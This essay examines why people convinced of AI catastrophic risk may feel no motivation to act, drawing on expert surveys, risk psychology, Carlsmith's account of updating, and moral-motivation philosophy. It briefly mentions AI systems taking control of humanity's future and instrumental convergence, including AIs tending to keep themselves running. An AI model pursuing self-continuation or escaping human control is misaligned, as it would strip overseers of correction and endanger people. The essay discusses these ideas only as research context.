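# Emotional motivation and intellectual conviction in AI safety work

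## What it means to be convinced but not motivated

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some people have read the arguments for it and agree that it may be among the most important problems in the world, but feel no pull to work on it. They describe themselves as intellectually convinced but emotionally unmoved. Others find this hard to understand, because the same stakes excite them.

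People in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two scenarios that need not involve extinction. Humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a small group could use such systems to seize power and keep it.

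Many AI safety workers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good. This probably helps explain why some say they are convinced but not motivated. Someone who raises money for cancer research after a parent's death already cared about the cause and may never have needed an argument for it. An effective altruist may compare a dozen causes by how many people each affects and how few work on it, and choose one they had never worried about.

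Intellectual conviction means accepting on reflection that a claim is true and important. Emotional motivation is a felt pull to act, which can come from hope, care, interest or pride as well as fear. Gut-level belief lies between the two and shows in a person's feelings and automatic expectations as well as in what they say. Someone who moved the kitchen bin yesterday knows where it is but still drops the teabag where it used to stand. Similarly, a person can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and still picture their retirement without any doubt or unease.

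Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, told a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) at a picnic on AI risk that he now steps onto crosswalks while cars are still coming, because he thinks saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of a collision. If the collision would kill him, that trade breaks even at about 32 years of remaining life (ten seconds times 100 million is a billion seconds), so it makes sense only for someone who expects to live less than that, as Callender says he does. He surely underestimates the chance of a collision. He may also be calculating rather than feeling anything, and a remark to a reporter isn't enough to tell which. Still, his view of AI has affected a decision that has nothing to do with AI, which never happens for many convinced people.

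### Four places to stop

A person who spends a career on AI safety has usually accepted the argument for the work, been emotionally moved by it, started working and continued for years. Some people stop at each of these steps, for different reasons.

By the autumn of 2026, the argument for working on AI safety was hard to miss, but many people who heard it rejected it. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a public dispute that peaked in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI firms of gambling with people's lives. It also covers the effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called fears of existential risk overblown. Andreessen's disagreement is enough to explain why he does not work on AI safety. But unpersuaded and unmotivated people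 look much the same from the outside, and some who say they are convinced may only be polite.

Someone who feels the weight of the argument experiences worry, urgency, hope or persistent curiosity. Starting means changing what they do, for example by applying for a job, switching a thesis topic or joining a protest. Continuing is a separate matter, because whatever got them through the first month may be gone by the third year.

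The order can vary. A programmer can take a safety job because the technical problem is interesting and feel the danger only later, or never. Leaving an employer also doesn't always mean stopping safety work. Coxon's public resignation was advocacy, which falls within AI safety as defined above.

In an undated note, *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, Issa Rice discusses the gap between accepting the argument for AI safety and starting work on it. He thinks even mild interest is rare, since a person has to get past the impression that the whole thing is silly science fiction. But he has also seen rationalists, members of a community that formed around online writing about how to reason well, who "believe in AI safety" (the quotation marks are his) and do nothing about it. He finds two of their excuses too easy: that AI safety is not their comparative advantage, meaning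 that they would give up more by doing it than other people would, and that the problem seems impossible.

Rice has no name for whatever makes someone drop their other plans. He thinks he lacked it in 2016 and had it by 2019, but he does not say what happened in between.

Rice also discusses two rather different groups together. The rationalists who do nothing may well never have felt the force of the argument. He then asks what separates full-time workers from the droves of people who contact 80,000 Hours about AI safety, but those people have already acted by writing to a careers service. Many of them presumably feel motivated but have gone no further because they lack a post, a skill, savings or nerve. What would help the first group could be useless to the second. The word "snap" is also slightly misleading, because it makes a change of feeling and a change of job sound like one event.

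The excuses sometimes deserve a fairer hearing than Rice gives them. A good epidemiologist who stays in epidemiology may be right that her comparative advantage lies there. 80,000 Hours ranks the challenges from advanced AI as the most pressing problems in the world, yet it says that not every reader should drop what they are doing to work on them. Because an excuse and a sound reason can be worded the same way, an observer can't tell them apart from the words alone.

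People who did start working on AI safety give reasons that are no more revealing. Matthew Khoriaty, another guest at the picnic, told Marketplace that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, at a third of the pay. He said that the world is at risk and that he wants to reduce the risk. Rice's rationalists would agree that the world is at risk, so they must differ from Khoriaty in their desire to reduce the risk, or in circumstances that neither he nor they mention.

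### Concern is commoner than work

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some idea of how many people get as far as the first step. Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge AI safety programme, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and estimates that about one in ten replied. His sample was 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements, had them read one of four short passages about AI, and then asked them to rate the statements again.

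Before the reading, 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics and industry respondents both leaned toward agreement, averaging 3.95 and 3.71 on a scale from one to five, so the few safety researchers, who averaged 4.71, do not account for the result.

That 77% is easy to overinterpret. In the same round, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defines as AI that beats the best human scientists at scientific and technical research) is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered the items behind the 77% and the 43%, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. A researcher can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it, but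 that position is a good deal weaker than the conviction that AI safety is among the most important problems in the world. Field's statement is also about what researchers in general should do, so someone can agree with it without feeling concerned, let alone changing jobs.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people may know the term better because they already worried about AI and read about it.

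One of the survey's reading passages, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid account of the near future, while another was an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved after either, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also measured only agreement and did not ask whether anyone felt worse after reading Aschenbrenner.

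Field acknowledges the other weaknesses. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme he belonged to. His paper dates from January 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. Still, a much larger survey points the same way. 80,000 Hours reports that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and that the median respondent gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI. Between a third and a half of respondents put it at 10% or more.

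Nobody has a precise count of the people who work on AI safety. A 2025 analysis put the number at 1,100, which 80,000 Hours considers too low because it covers only organisations that label their own work as AI safety. Its own estimate is a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader he is confident that the number working on misalignment (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He bases this on knowing the organisations, so it is hardly an independent check on 80,000 Hours' figure. 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates but has not published them.

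The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also have few people working on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, which Mint published in March 2026 as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm identified 373 people in full-time safety work among more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that this was too low but offered no numbers of their own. Anthropic added that safety work runs through all its key teams. The count includes people who protect users' mental health, which is valuable work but mostly has little to do with extinction.

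The best available figure is therefore "a few thousand", though it is rough. Even so, far more researchers are concerned about safety than work on it. A third to a half of Grace's respondents is roughly 900 to 1,400 people, which is about as many as the whole 2025 count of the field and includes only the worried researchers who answered one survey. In Field's sample, 77% thought that researchers should be concerned and 9% were safety researchers, and his recruiting almost certainly inflated the 9%.

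A lack of motivation may not explain the whole gap. Posts need funding before anyone can fill them, and some convinced people have good reasons to do other work. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the number of people who are convinced but not motivated. The true number could be far lower, and neither survey was designed to measure it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence about the missing motivation comes from first-person accounts, such as forum posts, notes like Rice's, and remarks to reporters. An honest account proves that an experience exists. Rice changed between 2016 and 2019, so such a change is possible. But we can't tell from Rice's account how many people change, or whether Rice would have changed anyway. Writers also select themselves. People who found a purpose in AI safety have more reason to post about it than people who drifted away without much regret.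 The picnic is an extreme case of this selection. Everyone the reporter spoke to there expressed urgency, but they had all chosen to spend a Sunday afternoon discussing slowing AI down.

Surveys of people already in the field can give better evidence of frequency. A small 2026 survey suggests how common some of the strains of the work are, but its percentages are imprecise because it had few respondents, and people worn out enough to leave are the hardest to reach.

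The best evidence about causes comes from psychologists who have studied other groups, such as charity donors or employees in other occupations. Experimenters can test a cause in a way that memoirs can't, for example by showing a random half of the participants one victim and the other half a thousand, then comparing how much each half gives. But donors in an experiment give a few dollars on one afternoon to help people who are suffering now, while someone considering a career in AI safety would give up years to prevent something that has never happened and that many informed people do not expect. Findings about how badly people grasp very large numbers have a fair chance of applying to AI safety, which also involves very large numbers. Findings about nurses call for more caution, because nurses see their patients every day.

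## Why a danger that people believe in may not feel real

People judge how likely and how bad a danger is, and they also feel something about it, such as dread or unease. Judgement and feeling usually agree, but they depend on partly different things, so a person can sincerely believe in a danger and feel nothing. Psychologists worked out much of the explanation from experiments with electric shocks, card games and insurance. None involved AI, but several first-person accounts from people in AI safety fit the findings well.

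### What feelings respond to

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the research and concluded that when people's feelings about a risk conflict with their judgement of it, they often act on their feelings.

Some of the evidence comes from a card game that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues ran. Players drew from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also held occasional losses so large that anyone who stuck with them lost money. Players with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, but they went back to the $100 decks sooner after a loss than other players did, and often went bankrupt. Healthy players showed a jump in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, just before they drew from a risky deck, and the patients did not. People who are unmoved by AI risk are in a similar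 position, although they don't have brain damage. They know about the danger but don't feel alarmed when they think about the future.

Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the injuries may have had other effects that explain the bad play. They also note that the patients would have beaten everyone else in a game where the risky decks paid better, since lacking an emotional warning does harm only when the warning would have been right.

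Whether a danger feels real depends a lot on how vividly it is described. Hearing that Jack died in a car accident has less effect than hearing that a lorry rolled onto his car and crushed his skull, although he died in both cases. In one experiment, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Arguments about AI risk are mostly abstract. They usually use terms like "misalignment" and "loss of control", and even people who accept them have no shared picture of who would die, where, or of what.

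The probability of a danger has little effect on how strongly people feel about it. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20. The typical answer rose from $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a brief, painful electric shock, the answer rose only from $7 to $10. In other experiments, people waited through a countdown to a possible shock, and their bodies reacted to how strong the shock would be but not to how likely it was, unless the experimenter had told them that the chance was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the feeling comes from a mental picture of the shock, which is much the same at 1% as at 99%.

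If that finding carries over to AI, a better argument that raises someone's estimate from 5% to 30% may barely change how they feel. A low estimate would also be a poor explanation for indifference, since people were willing to pay $7 to avoid even a 1% chance of something they could easily picture. The indifference more likely comes from being unable to picture the danger.

Fear also grows as an event gets closer, even when nothing else about it changes. Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect a strong shock in three, six or twelve minutes, and those with twelve minutes to wait had the slowest heartbeats. Ned Welch, one of the review's co-authors, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. On the day, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. An AI catastrophe has no set date, and even people who expect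 one within five years face a much longer wait than Breznitz's subjects did. Applying results from minutes to years is a big extrapolation, but it would be odd if the effect reversed.

Evolution may also play a part. People learn to fear snakes and spiders very quickly, but many feel little fear of cars, guns and cigarettes, which kill far more people. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people fear these newer hazards less than their own judgement of the risk would warrant, and they name global warming and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as likely cases. The same presumably applies to software in a data centre.

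### Learning about a danger by description

Elke Weber, a co-author of that review, later asked why the public was so much less alarmed about climate change than climate scientists were. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) says people can come to feel at risk by living through bad outcomes or by hearing about them from experts, usually as statistics. She thinks hearing about them works less well.

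Her example is a childhood vaccine. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after it, and some decide against it. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated thousands of children with almost no trouble. An experiment by Weber and two colleagues shows how large the difference can be. People chose between a deck in which every card paid $9 and a deck in which nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both averaged $9 a card. When a pie chart showed them the odds, 72% chose the certain $9. When they learned the odds by turning over as many cards as they liked, only 24% did.

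Weber attributes the gap to the extra weight people give to recent experience. A rare blank card has usually not come up lately, so people give it too little weight, but they give it too much when it has just come up.

Most people use AI for help with emails, homework and code, and each uneventful day adds to their good experience of it. Nobody has experienced human extinction or could learn from it afterward, so people can only learn about the worst outcome in advance through descriptions. Weber ends her paper with a related worry that personal experience of a warming climate will eventually teach people a great deal, but perhaps too late for them to use it.

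Learning about a danger from a description also depends on trusting whoever describes it. *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) lists a lack of trust among the reasons scientists' accounts of climate change don't get through. The public has at least as much reason to hesitate over what experts say about AI, since they disagree openly.

The comparison with climate change fails in one respect. Studies of many hazards have found that people feel most at risk from things that seem catastrophic and outside their control, and from things that are new and hard to observe. According to Weber, climate change seemed gradual and familiar, and people could imagine escaping it by moving, say from Miami to Vancouver. Advanced AI is new, its makers don't fully understand it, and nobody can move away from it. By these standards it ought to frighten people more than global warming did.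 It is therefore a little surprising that some people who accept the danger still feel nothing. This again suggests that they have no picture of the danger, or that they have doubts they haven't admitted.

### Believing one thing and reacting to another

Philosophers use the word "alief" for the reaction that lags behind. Tamar Gendler begins *Alief and Belief* (2007) with the Skywalk, a glass platform that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the bottom. Visitors believe that it will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would walk out on it, yet some of them cling to the side. Gendler says that they believe they are safe but "alieve" that they are in danger. An alief, in her sense, combines an impression, a feeling and an impulse to act, and a person's surroundings can set it off directly. On the Skywalk, the impression is of a long drop and the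 impulse is to get off.

She argues that more familiar explanations don't account for the visitors' hesitation. They don't think they are taking a chance on the glass, as someone who leaves an umbrella at home may be taking a chance on the weather. They haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do something more drastic than hesitate. They aren't deceiving themselves either, because they will tell anyone who asks that the platform is safe. In an example from her own life, she had left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend for that reason, and while thanking him she began looking in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

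With AI the mismatch is reversed. The Skywalk feels dangerous although it is safe, whereas someone who is convinced of the danger from AI but unmoved by it lives in surroundings that feel safe. The mechanism could well be the same. A street with a bakery and a bus stop triggers the reactions of an ordinary day, whatever the person walking down it thinks will happen in the next decade.

The argument that rules out doubt applies less well to AI risk. Visitors to the Skywalk stake their lives on the glass, which shows that they believe it is safe. Someone who says that AI might kill everyone and carries on as before has staked nothing on that claim, so it is less clear what they believe. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) offers a rival account of such cases. He distinguishes what a person sincerely judges in the moment from belief as a standing disposition, and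 holds that when the two differ the person is in an "in-between" state. On that view, the lack of feeling would be a sign that the person only partly believes in the danger.

People can act on a belief before it feels real to them. In early 2020, when New York had a handful of confirmed COVID cases, one effective altruist living there became convinced that hundreds of thousands of people would die. This person warned their parents about large events and joined others in urging their university to move classes online, but was still shocked when it did.

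### How AI risk became real to Joe Carlsmith

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the same lag over ten years. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote it, first heard about AI risk in 2013 from a man who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether he meant the sort of thing that happens in the film *I, Robot*, but the man did not laugh.

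Carlsmith read more, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and decided that the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but it still felt abstract. When he thought about nuclear war he saw burning cities, and when he thought about engineered diseases he saw body bags. For AI he had only "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. He looked at farmland from a bus and wondered whether he was supposed to picture it covered in computers. Late one night at the institute, where he now worked, he asked a passer-by in the kitchen how to imagine an AI killing them, and the man said "whirling knives."

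He met some colleagues who were badly frightened, and many who, like him, were intellectually convinced but did not feel the danger. At the time he took this as a reason for suspicion, because gut feelings can be more reliable than reasoning. He later trusted his gut less on this subject, partly because of two comparisons. Young men going off to war may say they expect the trenches to be awful, but not yet expect it the way they will once they are there. Everyone knows they will die, but many people seem to learn it afresh when a doctor shows them the scans.

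His own gut feeling changed when he tried the language models of early 2023. He had seen the trends, had no theory about why they would stop, and would have predicted roughly what he found, but some part of him was still surprised. Around the same time, when he was already one of the people warning about AI, he had a nightmare in which a new AI system wrote every person in a crowd an impossibly well-informed message. When he read his, he thought, "it's just like they said".

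His experience is what the psychology would predict, since trying the models gave him first-hand knowledge in place of a description. But this is one man's recollection, written soon after the change, and his work was already about AI risk.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work that today's AI systems build on, have also talked about this in public. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. His feelings seem to have followed slowly, if at all. In a 2025 podcast interview he said that he could see the threat intellectually but had not come to terms with it emotionally. Hinton knows the field well, so his case suggests that more technical knowledge wouldn't close the gap between belief and feeling. Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt lost over his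 life's work. This is weaker evidence of a lag between the two, because he was describing distress after changing his mind.

### A change of mind that one can foresee

Carlsmith concludes from his surprise that if people can already tell that seeing a more capable AI will make them think disaster more likely, they should raise their estimates now.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Asked about the future, she says that in three years she will have seen much better systems, and that she is equally likely to end up believing 30% or still believing 5%. Her two answers don't fit together. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it:

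0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

So she should say 17.5% today. If she says 5%, she is expecting news that can only raise her estimate or leave it unchanged, and she has no reason to wait for that news before accounting for it.

People can still reasonably predict which way an estimate will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, has a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so their average confidence after reading it is still 99%.

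The same rule limits how much someone should expect their estimate to rise. Let p be today's probability and q the chance that it will one day reach at least x times p. The average of the later probabilities is then at least q × x × p. Since that average must equal p, q can be at most 1/x. Someone at 5% should therefore give at most a one-in-six chance to ever reaching 30%, but the woman in the example gave it one in two. The limit also applies to pessimists, so a person who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

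Carlsmith thinks that distance causes the inconsistency. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If they actually met such a model they would put the chance of doom at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, so their estimate today should be 42%. But they have only a description of GPT-6 to go on. They guess that meeting it would leave them at 20%, and arrive at 18%. This person could lose money. They would agree now to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then. When the day comes they think it is worth $50. (Collecting on it would be a problem for everyone.)

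He made this kind of mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan and act for themselves would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. If nearly all of the danger comes from such systems, the two figures imply that he would put the chance of disaster at only about 8% once the systems existed. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

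The rule works only if the later estimate deserves trust. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying. They know they will think a crash far more likely once on board, but they should not raise their estimate before boarding. He generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he concedes that some people's estimates swing from day to day with whichever arguments they have in mind. He also concedes that a person who finds an old estimate was wrong should say "oops" and change it, without worrying about consistency. Seeing a danger up close can also make it feel less real. People get used to things quickly, and when an AI does something they once thought alarming, their surroundings and everyday problems are the same as before.

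Carlsmith's argument is convincing about probability estimates but less so about feelings. Someone can put the risk at 17.5% now, feel calm, and expect to be terrified later at the same 17.5% without breaking any rule of probability. And if the shock experiments are any guide, people will hardly feel the change when their estimate rises from 5% to 17.5% on paper. The calculation does give them a better estimate to act on while the feeling is still missing.

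### Trying to make the belief felt

Some people deliberately try to make the danger feel real. For climate change, Weber recommended showing people concrete simulations of what it would do to their own homes. One rationalist has proposed a much harsher exercise for AI. Participants close their eyes and imagine hosting an evening drinks party in their own living room, which they picture in detail, down to the light and the sofa. They greet each friend by name. Then a chemical signal activates a virus that everyone already carries, and they watch their guests collapse one by one and hear their last words.

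Unlike the usual arguments, the exercise offers a picture of something happening now, with familiar people in it. Its inventor reports feeling more motivated and more attached to the cause because of it, but does it only half-heartedly because it hurts, and says people who aren't ready should skip it. There is some evidence that the technique can affect people physically. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which training people to form vivid images strengthened their physical reactions to scripts designed to make them angry or afraid.

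Stronger fear may not lead to better action. At a state fair in the 1960s, researchers showed visitors films about smoking and lung cancer that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. The most frightened visitors cut down their smoking more than the others, but they were less willing to have a chest X-ray, which might have brought bad news.

Weber describes two further problems. People who worry enough about a risk to act tend to take one step and stop, apparently because that step relieves the worry. American farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s would change how they farmed, or how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Worry also seems to be in limited supply. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a bad seasonal forecast, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although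 the political situation had not changed. A scare might therefore get someone to sign a petition without keeping them in a research job.

The picture can also be hopeful. One person who works full-time on AI risk, and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%, suggests imagining in detail how good life could be if things go well. He is glad that he doesn't feel as much fear as his estimate might warrant. He says more terror would probably make him work a little harder for a while, and then he might burn out.

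Nathan Barnard's experience shows how harmful it can be to start feeling a danger. He was a student who ran his university's effective altruism group, and he wrote *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* in reply to Carlsmith's essay. About six months earlier, he had begun to feel, rather than just accept intellectually, both that he would die one day and that AI might cause a catastrophe. He became depressed. His motivation to work fell dramatically, and he came to care about his own survival more than helping others. He put off his exams, expected a lower mark in his degree, and ran the group badly. He also found it harder to think clearly, including about which problems matter most.

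Feeling his beliefs about AI emotionally led him to examine them more closely, and he thinks his opinions on AI safety are somewhat better for it. On balance, though, he judges that feeling his beliefs made him worse at forming true ones and reduced the good he could do.

Barnard says that other people may fare better. He has a history of ruminative OCD, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that consists mainly of intrusive, repetitive thoughts, and he had other difficulties at the time. He also came to feel his own mortality in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the depression was about AI. A commenter on his post knew of other people whose mental health had suffered after they took pessimistic views of AI to heart, but gave no numbers. Carlsmith replied that having accurate gut feelings and living well with them are separate problems, and his essay had already warned that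 making doom vivid isn't always productive.

Barnard had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from the attempt. The same goes for anyone who is already doing the work, or who would start tomorrow if they had a job offer. They would lose sleep and concentration for motivation they don't need. Barnard thinks almost everyone with ruminative OCD should avoid the attempt, and it seems wise to extend that to anyone with a history of depression or severe anxiety.

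The people with the most to gain are in good mental health and have long been convinced, but have done nothing despite having the means to act. Even they have little reason to start with the drinks party. They could write down what they expect a new AI system to do and how worried they expect to be afterwards, then give it a hard task from their own job and watch it work. If they end up more worried than they predicted, they have learned something about their estimate of the danger as well as their nerves. If the system is less impressive than they feared, they can lower the estimate. Carlsmith's gut feeling changed roughly this way, and the only harm he mentions is one bad dream.

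## Whether a lack of motivation shows a lack of belief

Someone who has accepted the arguments about AI for years and still feels no motivation to act may wonder whether they believe them. Philosophers have long argued over the more general question of whether a person can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and have no motivation to do it.

In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, the philosopher Danielle Bromwich imagines someone persuading a friend, just before the polls close on election day, that he morally ought to vote. The friend agrees, then says he is going home to bed. Asked about voting, he says he knows he ought to but doesn't see why that gives him a motive. Most people would be baffled, and some would conclude that he hadn't really agreed.

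### Internalists and externalists

Motivational internalists think that judging an act right always brings some motivation to do it, although a stronger desire may outweigh it. Michael Smith, who defended a version of this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994), limits the claim to people who are practically rational. Externalists, including David Brink and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, hold that a person can make this judgement without being motivated to act on it. They think the judgement motivates only when combined with a separate desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral, which most people have but some may lack. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, quotes Brink's example of keeping a costly promise. Brink believes fairness requires him to keep it, and he wants to be fair. Without that desire, he says, his belief "would lead nowhere".

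Smith's main argument is about how people's motivation changes when their moral judgements change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this easily, since the new judgement brings new motivation. Smith thinks an externalist has to credit Jones with a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because a good person cares directly about justice or her family. Svavarsdóttir replies that when someone judges that they ought to help, a wish to be moral can lead them to want to help, and that the wish to help can then last on its own.

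Many effective altruists seem to have the general desire that Smith dislikes. Such a person may want very much to do good without ever coming to want to work on AI safety in particular.

The dispute is also about a narrower kind of judgement than most convinced people make. Neither side thinks that a purely factual belief has to motivate anyone. A person can believe that an antibiotic cures an infection without wanting to take it, and "AI might cause a catastrophe" is also a factual belief. "AI safety is among the most important problems" is closer to a moral judgement, but it still isn't "I ought to work on AI safety". Someone who thinks that other people are better placed to do the work can accept the first claim and reject the second, and their lack of motivation shouldn't surprise an internalist.

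### Stocker's cases

The hardest cases for internalism involve people who are neither confused nor lying, and come from a 1979 paper by Michael Stocker. He points out that people lose the desire to do good through tiredness, apathy, despair or a feeling of uselessness, without changing their minds about how much good there is to do. In the passage Swartzer quotes, Stocker says such a person often "sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will or strength to pursue it.

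*Weakness of the will and the appearance of the good* (2008), a set of university lecture notes, reproduces Stocker's discussion of another example, a politician who could help some people but is bitter about how he was treated and has stopped caring about them. He still believes that helping them would be good, but he doesn't want to do it. Stocker thinks the bitterness is enough to explain this, without assuming that the politician is after some other good, such as his own peace of mind.

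Smith accepts that depression can remove a person's motivation without changing their judgement. He replies that people who make a moral judgement lack the motivation to act on it only when they are irrational, so a depressed person is not a counterexample to a claim about rational people. But he says that people like Bromwich's friend, who has no such excuse, try to make moral judgements and fail.

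The philosopher Adina Roskies has pointed out a problem with this reply. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then Smith's claim is true by definition and we learn very little from it. It wouldn't help an unmotivated believer to learn that either her belief or her rationality is at fault, since she wants to know which.

A person can lose motivation without seeming irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who thinks she ought to work for the sick and poor, does so for 20 years, and then decides she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to do the work but has no motivation to do it, and she need not be depressed. Some internalists have loosened their view to include her, saying that a moral judgement can be genuine without motivation if it is suitably connected to judgements that did motivate, such as her own earlier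 ones. That would cover someone who cared intensely about AI risk in 2023 and is now indifferent, though it is less clear that it covers someone who never cared.

Other internalists defend the view without concessions. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, argues that nobody has produced a clear case of a person who understands moral terms, sincerely makes a moral judgement and has no motivation to act on it. Inaction doesn't prove a lack of motivation, because a stronger desire can outweigh a weak motivation every time. By his standard, someone who feels slightly guilty whenever AI safety comes up may already have all the motivation that internalism requires. Milevski admits that medical evidence can overturn a supposed truth about concepts. Philosophers used to say that pain was unpleasant by definition, until doctors found patients with a rare brain injury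 who feel pain and don't mind it.

Roskies thinks that cases of brain injury also refute internalism. People with damage like that of Damasio's card players can reason normally about moral questions but seem to lack the usual emotional response and motivation. Her critics answer that these patients don't fully grasp moral concepts, or that they are in fact motivated.

The example of depression may not help either side much. Swartzer observes that depressed people also fail to act on their desires. If their inaction showed that moral judgements can't motivate, it would show the same about desires, which Brink relies on to explain action. Michael Cholbi, in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation*, also concludes that depressed people are not a counterexample to internalism.

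The dispute affects how much an unmotivated believer should read into the missing motivation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 people who say they ought to work on AI safety really believe it, and that 18 of the other 20 feel no pull. If half of the real believers also feel none, then 40 of the 58 unmoved people are believers, or 69%, which is only a little below the original 80%. If internalists are right and, say, 95% of real believers feel some pull, then only four of the 22 unmoved people are believers, or 18%. Nobody has measured the real figures, but the tired and despairing people Stocker describes are common enough that the first case seems closer to the truth. A lack of motivation is therefore a reason to examine the belief, but weak evidence that the person doesn't hold it.

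### Tiredness, borrowed belief and hidden objections

Some unmotivated people fully believe in the risks from AI but have no energy to act. Swartzer's observation suggests how to recognise them. Depression usually affects more than one part of life, so someone who has also stopped phoning friends and reading novels has little reason to think their lack of motivation shows a lack of belief about AI. They may still want to help. *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a philosopher's account of being paralysed by depression, expresses bafflement at the claim that severely depressed people want nothing. A person in this state probably needs medical help more than further persuasion about AI risk.

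Another kind of person has borrowed the belief from people they trust. The philosopher R. M. Hare noticed that people sometimes call an act "right" when they mean only that others judge it right. People can say "AI safety is the most important problem" in the same way. A commenter on the 2022 post *How I failed to form views on AI safety* accepted the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* almost at once. But the more he learned, the less he felt he had independent views on what research matters or when transformative AI will arrive. He realised that on such questions he mostly adopted a weighted average of the views of effective altruists he respected, which seemed to him "kind of bad".

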